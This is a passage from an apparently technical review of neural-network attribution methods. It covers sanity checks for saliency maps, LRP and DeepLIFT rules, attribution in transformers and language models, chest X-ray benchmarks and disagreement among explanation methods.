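The alignment measure separated the methods in the same way. Random signals reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 under every modified rule except DeepLIFT and LRP's basic z-rule, though one LRP setting with large negative weights converged less strongly on VGG-16. The z-rule is the ε-rule with ε set to zero, so in a ReLU network it gives the same scores as gradient × input.

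Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in the code that produced the original results for guided backpropagation. The bug had kept the method's maps identical even when the early layers were randomized. With the bug fixed, the method still failed for the later layers, and that failure alone disqualifies it as an explanation of the predicted class.

### Why positive-only rules converge

The worst affected rules pass back only positive contributions. In the toy network from earlier, the z-rule divides h₁'s relevance of 4 into 6 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. LRP's αβ-rule instead divides the relevance among the positive contributions and, separately, among the negative ones. It then multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by −β, where α − β = 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, x₁ gets 8 and x₂ gets −4. With α = 1 and β = 0, x₁ gets all 4 and x₂ gets nothing. Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation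 Backprop also use this positive-only rule.

Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two neurons, a and b. Neuron a passes 80% of its relevance to a in the layer below and 20% to b, while neuron b passes 30% to a and 70% to b. An explanation of class A starts with (1, 0), and one of class B starts with (0, 1). The last two columns show what happens if b passes −30% to a instead of 30%.

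| Layers passed | Class A, no negatives | Class B, no negatives | Class A, one negative | Class B, one negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.30, 0.70) | (0.80, 0.20) | (−0.30, 0.70) |
| 2 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.45, 0.55) | (0.58, 0.30) | (−0.45, 0.43) |
| 10 | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.60, 0.40) | (−0.09, 0.00) | (−0.01, −0.09) |

Without negative entries, each layer mixes the two signals and halves the difference between them, so after ten layers the maps for the two classes are practically the same. With the negative entry, the numbers shrink but the two signals remain nearly perpendicular. Software rescales maps before displaying them, so the shrinking doesn't matter.

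Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting signal into a multiple of the same pattern. Dense layers meet these conditions. Convolutions converge more slowly because each filter mixes only neighbouring locations. Even so, the positive-only rule brought the median similarity above 0.999999 on the six-layer network.

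The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 still converged in the experiments despite its negative entries, so negative entries don't guarantee that the classes stay distinct. Guided backpropagation applies a ReLU to the gradient in the backward pass, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it also loses the information from the later layers.

### How DeepLIFT avoids the problem

Sixt and colleagues analyse a version of DeepLIFT that keeps positive and negative relevance separate but lets them affect each other at every linear layer. If a neuron's activation rose, its positive relevance is the positive relevance from the layer above times the positive weights, plus the negative relevance from the layer above times the negative weights.

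To test whether this mixing protects DeepLIFT, they removed it, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. The two streams no longer interacted, and each became a converging product of matrices. This holds for the negative stream too, because multiplying two matrices without positive entries gives one without negative entries. The altered DeepLIFT was among the fastest methods to converge. Since nothing else had changed, this is strong evidence that the mixing prevents the collapse.

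Captum's version of DeepLIFT doesn't separate the two streams, but the theorem doesn't apply to it either, because this version multiplies by the network's signed weights, as ordinary backpropagation does.

Gradients and methods built from them, such as Integrated Gradients, avoid the problem for the same reason. Occlusion has no backward rule, and changing the last layer directly changes its scores.

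### Composite LRP rules

Many LRP users apply different rules to different layers, commonly the z-rule for the dense layers near the output and the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that this combination helped only partly. On VGG-16, which has several dense layers, randomizing the weights changed the maps, but mostly by making whole areas brighter or darker while the detail inside each area stayed the same. According to the alignment measure, this happened because random signals stayed distinct through the dense layers but began to converge as soon as the αβ-rule was applied.

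ResNet-50 has only one dense layer. The backward pass goes from that layer to a pooling layer, which sends the same signal to every location. The composite rule therefore can't change the relative brightness of different areas there, and the maps still converged across the whole picture.

Another remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen one. This shows the difference between classes, but both maps still come from rules that converge.

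### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank methods. Most of them had helped to invent LRP. They first showed that guided backpropagation did badly in the randomisation test. But when they replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each picture with blurred patches, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than plain gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients.

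The two results can be reconciled. ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, and covering that object lowers the score for the correct class. A map that highlights the object whichever class the user asks about can therefore do well in a deletion test. It would be much less useful for a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the user wants to know which animal led to which label. Results from deletion tests are also mixed for guided backpropagation, which did no better than a random ranking under ROAR.

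Their second argument is that noise can improve a method's score. SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, and independent noise maps have none. A method that produced fresh noise each time would therefore get an excellent score on the randomization test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, so their scores may be too favorable.

Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake relevant, so a correct map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. ResNets also have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the new logits still correlated with the old ones.

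Strong activations also tend to stay influential. For example, one group of neurons may be ten times as active as another group of the same size. If random weights give the more active group a positive total effect on the next neuron, the less active group has only about a 3% chance of having a larger effect.

These are good reasons not to treat a lower SSIM as evidence of a better explanation, but they don't answer the criticism of the positive-only rules. Sixt and colleagues' random-class test doesn't scramble any weights, so its result can't be due to structure that remains after scrambling. Noise may have lowered the SSIM for gradient maps, but it can't have made two LRP maps almost identical. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the map, and they recommend using the weight-scrambling test only as a yes-or-no check.

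### Revised versions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to correct for noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each picture before comparing them. They also randomised the layers in order, starting nearest the input. As Binder and colleagues would predict, averaging made gradient-based methods look worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation or positive-only LRP. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If the averaging removed most of the noise, noise accounted for only about a tenth of the gap.

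Their other version doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It measures the entropy ξ of a map's values, which is high when the values are spread evenly over their range, and calculates how much it rises after all the weights become random:

score = (ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before

No method was best across the tasks. The measure avoids SSIM's bias but ignores position, so if randomisation moved all the relevance from a dog to a lamp without changing the distribution of values, the score would be 0, the same as for no change.

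The choice of similarity measure can reverse the result of a test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports results on 28 images for RISE, a method that covers random parts of the picture. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between old and new maps was 0.999, which suggests that nothing had changed. But the top tenths of the old and new maps overlapped by only 9.6%, about what chance would give. Smooth maps can have a high cosine similarity even when their brightest spots are in different places.

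*Playing the Network Backward* compares the routes that relevance takes through the network instead of the finished heatmaps. This comparison can distinguish a trained network from one with scrambled weights even when their heatmaps look alike. That is useful for studying a backward rule, but a person who sees only the heatmaps still can't tell the two networks apart.

The choice of pictures can also affect the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), by Yona and Greenfeld, uses pictures with more than one object, only one of which determines the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed on these pictures, highlighting the object that mattered for each trained network. This doesn't contradict the finding that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the class, because separately trained networks can differ in their early layers, and a map that reflects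 only those layers could still pass.

### How little a pass requires

A map that fails these tests may still be useful. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local, low-level features may be enough to predict the disease. But such a map can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights. A method that coloured the pixels at random, using the weights as the seed, would pass easily, although its maps would explain nothing. Small modifications can also make a failing method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) did this for gradient × input and LRP by making the labels compete for each pixel and setting the scores of irrelevant pixels to zero. The change may improve the maps, but passing the test doesn't prove it. DeepLIFT also passes, even though it can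 give nonzero scores to inputs that have no effect on the output, as it did for the network B − A.

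## Tests in transformers and language models

The tests so far mostly used convolutional networks. Today's language models are transformers, which multiply quantities that both depend on the input. DeepLIFT's basic rules don't cover such products, because the Linear rule needs fixed weights and the Rescale rule needs a function with a single input.

The products occur mainly in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. Each token has a query, a key and a value, three lists of numbers computed from the token's current state. The layer multiplies token j's query by token i's key to get a logit Zⱼᵢ. A softmax turns the logits for token j into attention weights Aⱼᵢ, which sum to 1, and the output for token j is a weighted sum of the values:

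Oⱼ = Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ Vᵢ

Attention resembles a linear layer whose weights change with the text. Many language models also contain gates, which multiply one function of the input by another.

### Why products break completeness

As the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂) from Ancona and colleagues showed earlier, DeepLIFT loses completeness if it uses Rescale for the ReLUs and the ordinary gradient for the product. At (2, 3), with a zero reference, the output is 3 and the Rescale multipliers are 0.5 and 1. Each factor's slope is the value of the other factor, so the contributions are

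x₁: 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3

x₂: 3 × 1 × 1 = 3

The contributions add up to 6, twice the actual change. Software that replaces slopes only at the nonlinearities, as Captum does, makes this error.

Integrated Gradients gives scores of 2.25 and 0.75, which add up to 3. The first ReLU is off for the first half of the path. Over the second half, the slopes for x₁ and x₂ average 2.25 and 0.5. Over the whole path, they average 1.125 and 0.25, and multiplying these averages by 2 and 3 gives the scores.

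Another remedy is to halve the contributions that pass through a product. Each input then gets 1.5, which is also its Shapley value, and the contributions add up correctly. Occlusion still gives (3, 3), because removing either factor makes the product 0.

Halving works only if both factors are 0 on the reference, and it then matches the product rule from the 2016 DeepLIFT preprint. In the earlier example, where the product rose by 14, halving gives 5 and 4, while the 2016 rule gives 8 and 6.

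### Two ways to pass relevance through attention

Researchers have developed LRP rules for attention. CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants. The weighted sum then becomes a linear layer, and all the relevance goes to the values. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives half the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights. It passes the attention weights' half back through the softmax to the logits, then divides it equally between queries and keys.

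Suppose a token has attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 for two other tokens, whose values are 4 and 8. The output is 3 + 2 = 5. CP-LRP gives the two values 3 and 2. AttnLRP gives them 1.5 and 1, and the attention weights get the same amounts. Its rule for the softmax is

R(Zᵢ) = Zᵢ × (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ × total relevance of the attention weights)

Logits of 1.1 and 0 produce these attention weights. The first logit gets a relevance of 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5), or about −0.41, and the second gets 0. The negative score makes sense, because more attention to the first token would mean less attention to the second, whose value is higher. But the total relevance has fallen from 5 to about 2.1.

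*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) calls the softmax approximation in those rules "non-conservative", and the example supports this second description.

CP-LRP gives a word no credit for directing attention towards other words, so AttnLRP's developers consider it unfaithful. AttnLRP relies on the softmax's slope at the actual logits, which You et al. argue can be a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed entirely.

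### The order of multiplication

The half split also depends on how the network groups its multiplications, as You et al. show. Take 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, the 4 gets half of the 24 and the other two share the rest, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are (12, 6, 6). Leave-one-out gives every number 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero removes the whole product. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gives each number 8. DeepLIFT's 2016 product rule has the same weakness as AttnLRP because it also splits each product in half when the reference is zero.

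To test this in a trained network, You and colleagues built a small attention network for handwritten digits. It had no softmax, so queries, keys and values could be multiplied in either order without changing the output. The correlation between the AttnLRP maps for the two orders was only 0.79, and their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated Gradients gave the same map for both orders, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37.

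In a standard transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications, so regrouping them would change the output. The experiment therefore shows that the problem can occur in a trained network, but not how much it affects maps of real language models.

### Leave-one-out and deletion tests on BERT

You et al. next compared the two treatments on BERT, an older transformer, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used single sentences from the SST dataset and longer reviews from IMDB. For leave-one-out, they masked one token at a time and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit.

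They also ran deletion tests, removing the highest-ranked tokens first and, separately, the lowest-ranked first. A good ranking should produce a large gap between the two results. The table includes attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
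|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on SST, but its advantage on IMDB is only 0.01. On deletion tests, AttnLRP does slightly better on SST and CP-LRP does better on IMDB, although You et al. write that AttnLRP does better on these tests.

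Leave-one-out, the standard the other methods are supposed to match, does worse than both LRP variants in the deletion tests. On IMDB, its gap is less than half of theirs. A long review usually contains many words that express the same opinion, so removing one may barely change the output, as in the saturation network. The IMDB test also removed tokens in blocks of 16, while leave-one-out had scored them one at a time. A method that correlates highly with leave-one-out is therefore a good substitute that needs less computation, but it isn't necessarily faithful to the model.

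You et al. switched some of BERT's 12 layers from AttnLRP to CP-LRP to find out where the softmax rule does the most harm. On SST, switching the last six layers raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.55, and they concluded that the middle and later layers matter most. The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well, since switching only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while switching the first seven raised it to 0.30.

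One mixture did well on both measures. It used AttnLRP in the first two layers and CP-LRP in the other ten, and had an SST correlation of 0.53 and a deletion gap of 0.95. However, You and colleagues tried more than 30 combinations, so some would probably look good by chance.

### Word order and new architectures

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers need separate information about each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier LRP methods gave this information no relevance. Some models add a position vector to each token's embedding, and their rule divides the relevance between the two in proportion to their values. Other models, including Llama, rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the position, and the rule gives the rotation half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key.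 The method then adds the positive position scores from every layer to the token's score.

On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on IMDB, the new method raised the score in a removal test from AttnLRP's 0.779 to 0.796. On Llama 3 without fine-tuning, the score rose from 0.365 to 0.377 for multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 for next-token prediction. Results were mixed on vision transformers, where the new method did worse than AttnLRP in half the comparisons that removed the highest-ranked parts of a picture first.

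Position scores alone reached 0.771 on the Llama 2 task, almost as high as AttnLRP. Bakish and colleagues take this as a sign that position carries much of the relevant information. But the rotation's score comes from the queries and keys, which also depend on the word itself, so it doesn't measure position alone. Including position also doesn't fully explain the improvement, because without separate positive scores for each layer, the method's result fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's.

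Software is another obstacle, because most LRP programs need a new rule for each new type of layer. AttnLRP's software uses a modified copy of every model it supports. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, avoid this with DynamicLRP, which has rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Deep-learning software doesn't store the inputs to an addition, since gradients don't require them, so DynamicLRP postpones dividing the relevance until it has recovered those inputs from elsewhere in the network.

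DynamicLRP covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 architectures, including a speech transformer. This coverage shows how widely the software can run, but not whether its maps are correct. On VGG, an image network, it scored 1.77 on a faithfulness measure, compared with 1.69 for a specialised implementation.

The choice of rule matters even for simple addition. Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to each term's absolute value. If the terms are 3 and −1, the output of 2 is split into 1.5 and 0.5, so the term that lowered the sum gets a positive score. LRP's ε-rule would give 3 and −1.

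### Patching components inside a model

Researchers use activation patching to find which internal components of a language model matter for a task. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy a component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how the output changes. The method resembles occlusion, with the second prompt supplying the fill value, and has the same drawback of needing a separate run for every component.

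Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a is a component's activation and L is the output measure, the estimate is

(a on the second prompt − a on the original) × ∂L/∂a

This is gradient × input with the second prompt as the reference. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP, a method called relevance patching. Like DeepLIFT, RelP multiplies a difference by a modified slope, but its coefficients, unlike DeepLIFT's multipliers, come only from the original run.

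Layer normalisation, which rescales activations throughout a transformer, shows why a modified gradient can help. A simple version divides a vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8). For the first output, 0.6, gradient × input assigns 0.384 to the first entry and −0.384 to the second. These contributions sum to 0 because rescaling the whole vector leaves the output unchanged. RelP treats the scaling factor, 1/5, as a constant, so the first entry gets 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 and the second gets 0.

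Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both approximations on 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]." The model has to predict the final name, and the second prompt in each pair swaps the two people. The table shows each method's correlation with activation patching, listing attribution patching before the slash and RelP after it. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output, and the MLPs are the dense layers that follow attention.

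| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
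| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

RelP agreed better with activation patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 small. RelP's correlations were lowest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, but one model isn't enough to establish that size was the cause.

These results don't show whether AttnLRP or CP-LRP is better, because the experiment used no special rule for attention. The improvement came from the rules for normalisation, activation functions and gates. Like occlusion, activation patching can miss components that can substitute for each other, and so can any method that approximates it closely.

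In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the parts of Pythia-70M that make a verb agree with its subject. They used RelP and Integrated Gradients to select small sets of internal features, then measured how much of the model's performance each set preserved. The two methods did about equally well, but Integrated Gradients needed ten steps along its path.

### Explaining generated text

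A classifier produces one output, but a chatbot's answer may contain hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the earlier ones. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that scoring only the prompt's direct effect on each token misses its indirect effect through earlier tokens in the answer.

Suppose a prompt has two words. The first generated token depends 90% on word 1 and 10% on word 2. The second depends 10% on word 1, 30% on word 2 and 60% on the first generated token. Word 2 seems three times as important as word 1 for the second token if we count only direct effects. If we add the influence that passes through the first generated token, word 1 gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and word 2 gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

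Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, makes this calculation with scores from any attribution method. They report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. To keep the calculation stable, CAGE sets negative scores to zero, so it can't show that a word made an output less likely. Walker and Ewetz cite guided backpropagation as a precedent for this, but that method's maps hardly depended on the class they were meant to explain.

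Faithfulness is also difficult to measure for generated text. Some tests keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that these tests keep more of the text when a method gives higher scores overall, and that this alone can make the method look better.

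They correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power that brings their average to a chosen level, which leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, scores of 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04 average 0.3. Their square roots are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.5, so the test keeps two of the four words on average.

Huang and Chan run the test in two ways. One recalculates the attention weights after removing words, and the other keeps the original weights, as CP-LRP also assumes. On Llama and Mistral models, their own method, Grad-ELLM, did well when the test removed important words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them.

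Jantsch and colleagues compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B with a more conventional test. They set the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens to zero, then kept only those tokens and zeroed the rest. The table shows the difference between the two results, and higher is better. The tasks are completing factual statements, answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and classifying film reviews (IMDB).

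| Method | Facts | SQuAD | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention weights | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Plain gradients did worse than random scores on two of the three tasks. Average attention weights beat Integrated Gradients on all three, although researchers had earlier criticised attention weights as unreliable explanations.

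Jantsch and colleagues' own method, Layer-wise Target Propagation, gave the best results. It divides credit between the factors of a gate, and between queries, keys and values, using adjustable shares that add up to 1. Giving a gate's factors equal shares reproduces the half split, and giving the values the whole share reproduces CP-LRP's treatment of attention. The comparison included neither LRP variant, so it doesn't show whether adjustable shares work better than fixed ones.

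DeepLIFT now appears in research on transformers and language models mainly as a baseline. Huang and Chan include it among the older gradient-based methods in their comparison, but You, Rezaei Jafari, Jantsch and their colleagues leave it out of their experiments. Researchers who want a rule for passing relevance backward through a transformer have usually adapted LRP instead.

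## Comparison with experts' markings, and studies of people who use the maps

The tests so far compared maps with the network's own behaviour or with patterns that researchers had planted. In medicine, researchers often compare maps with an expert's markings. A radiologist outlines the diseased area on an X-ray, and researchers judge each map by how closely it matches the outline. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) did this for DeepLIFT, occlusion, LRP, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and two methods related to Grad-CAM.

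### Seven methods against radiologists

The test set contained 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients, with ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and their outlines were treated as the correct answer. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to measure how well people do. The networks had been trained only on labels, not outlines.

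Saporta and colleagues turned each map into an outline by keeping the pixels above a threshold, then used two measures:

- **Overlap** is the area that both outlines share, divided by the total area they cover. If a map highlights 200 pixels, the radiologists marked 100, and 60 are in both, the overlap is 60/240 = 0.25.
- **Hit rate** is the share of cases in which the map's single highest pixel falls inside the radiologists' outline.

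The overlap and hit measures can give opposite results. In one example, a map of fluid around a lung had an overlap of only 0.078 but still counted as a hit.

Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The detailed analysis covers only Grad-CAM on one architecture, DenseNet121. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap was about a quarter lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower. For lung lesions its overlap was 76% lower, but for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) it was 56% higher. Radiologists also disagree about boundaries, and their best average overlap for any finding was 0.72, for an enlarged heart.

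Grad-CAM did better on large findings and worse on small, elongated or irregular ones. The network detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, but the maps for these devices had an overlap of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.357. Saporta and colleagues suspect that resolution is part of the problem. Grad-CAM produces a grid of 14 by 14 values, which software stretches over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. Each value covers a square roughly 143 pixels across, far wider than a thin tube.

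These explanations don't apply directly to DeepLIFT, which scores individual pixels. Its maps are speckled, so the researchers blurred them before measuring overlap, choosing the amount of blur on a separate set of X-rays. They didn't blur the maps for the hit rate, reasoning that noise doesn't matter when only the highest-scoring pixel is used. But a single stray pixel can decide that result, which puts speckled maps at a disadvantage.

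The occlusion maps used squares 40 pixels wide, placed side by side. The network's input was 320 by 320 pixels, so each map had only 64 scores, fewer than Grad-CAM's 196. Smaller or overlapping squares might have given a different result.

### Why agreement with experts isn't faithfulness

If a network recognises collapsed lungs by the tube that doctors insert to treat them, a faithful map will highlight the tube and disagree with a radiologist who outlined the collapsed area. Saporta and colleagues point out that low agreement can mean that the network relied on the wrong thing, that the map misrepresents the network, or both. The comparison can't distinguish these cases. They conclude that nobody should use such maps to check whether a network relies on the right part of an image. The DNA network that had learned an enzyme's cutting preferences is an example of a network relying on the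 wrong thing.

High agreement with an expert's marking is also ambiguous. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on X-rays of collapsed lungs and pneumonia. They did not test DeepLIFT or occlusion. They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pixel inside the expert's marking ranks above every pixel outside it.

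For comparison, they averaged all the markings in their training and validation data into one mask and used it for every patient. This mask contains no information about the network or the individual X-ray. On collapsed lungs it scored 0.142, significantly better than gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. Its score did not differ significantly from those of Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and their combination. Only XRAI, which scores whole regions of a picture, did better, with 0.224. On pneumonia the mask scored 0.465, and again only XRAI did better, with 0.519.

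On pneumonia, SmoothGrad's maps agreed better with the experts' markings after the network's trained weights were randomized. Random weights contain no information about pneumonia, so the better agreement can't reflect better medical reasoning.

Networks trained on experts' markings located the disease significantly better than the maps from any of the eight methods, scoring 0.404 on collapsed lungs and 0.596 on pneumonia. Arun and colleagues sensibly recommend using such networks when the aim is to find the disease, but these networks don't show why an existing classifier made its prediction.

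### Repeatability across training runs and architectures

Arun and colleagues also measured how much the maps change when a different network is used for the same task. They compared maps from two separately trained copies of Inception v3, and then maps from Inception v3 and DenseNet121. The table shows the highest and lowest structural similarity (SSIM, where 1 means identical maps) among the eight methods.

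| Comparison | Collapsed lung: highest | Collapsed lung: lowest | Pneumonia: highest | Pneumonia: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, trained twice | XRAI, 0.643 | SmoothGrad, 0.176 | XRAI, 0.836 | SmoothGrad, 0.270 |
| Two architectures | XRAI, 0.487 | Gradient, 0.169 | XRAI, 0.754 | SmoothGrad, 0.184 |

The networks trained to locate the disease were much more consistent on collapsed lungs, with a similarity of 0.976 between training runs. On pneumonia, their similarity was 0.802, slightly below XRAI's.

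Low repeatability is a practical problem for a hospital, because retraining a model could change its explanations even if its accuracy stayed the same. But it doesn't prove that the maps are wrong, since two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence. SSIM is also sensitive to noise, so it favours smooth maps here.

XRAI's high repeatability isn't clearly a strength either. Its maps changed too little to pass the researchers' test, even when the weights in every layer were randomised. A method that mostly traced the outlines in the X-ray would be very repeatable but explain little about the network. Saporta and colleagues dealt with variation between networks by averaging the maps of an ensemble. This improved Grad-CAM's overlap with the radiologists' markings on all ten findings, compared with a single network.

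Whether a network's maps appear stable can also depend on the method. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) took three networks trained on everyday photographs and adapted them to chest X-rays. They compared each network's maps before and after fine-tuning its earlier layers, using 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The table gives the average overlap between the highlighted areas.

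| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3's explanations appear most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201's with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, but ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are also closely related, so the study can't show how the networks would rank with DeepLIFT or occlusion. The results do support their narrower argument that a claim about stable explanations should name the method used.

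### What practitioners do when maps conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Hardly anyone compared raw scores across methods, because 24 of the 25 thought they were not directly comparable. The data scientists cared whether the methods gave the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

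Krishna and colleagues defined measures based on these concerns. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both. Suppose one method's top three features for a loan decision are income, age and debt, in that order, and another's are income, debt and savings. Feature agreement is 2/3, because income and debt are on both lists. Rank agreement is 1/3, because only income has the same rank on both.

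They applied six such measures to six attribution methods, four datasets and eight models, ranging from logistic regression to image networks, and found frequent disagreement. The median rank correlation below 0.5 that Sarpong and Commey cite comes from this study. Krishna and colleagues also describe earlier work by Neely and colleagues, who found disagreement in rankings among methods that included DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients.

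In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between explanations to the methods' differing assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. They would first ask whether the explanations really conflict. On this view, a disagreement is informative only if both methods explain the same output and use the same reference. For example, a DeepLIFT map of a logit with a black reference and an occlusion map of a probability with a grey fill could differ without either being wrong.

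Two methods can still disagree when they use the same reference and explain the same output. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and occlusion were both applied to the same output of the toy network with a reference of zero, but they gave x₂ scores of opposite sign because they divided the inputs' joint effects differently. The data scientists were therefore right not to compare raw values, but signs and rankings can also differ for legitimate reasons. For example, slopes and contributions ranked the two investments in opposite orders.

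*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes instead that developers control how much the maps disagree while training the model. This might spare users some confusion. But attribution methods agree on linear models, so training for agreement could work by making the network more nearly linear. The maps of the new network would then agree, but users still wouldn't know which map of the original network was right.

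### Do heatmaps help people predict a network?

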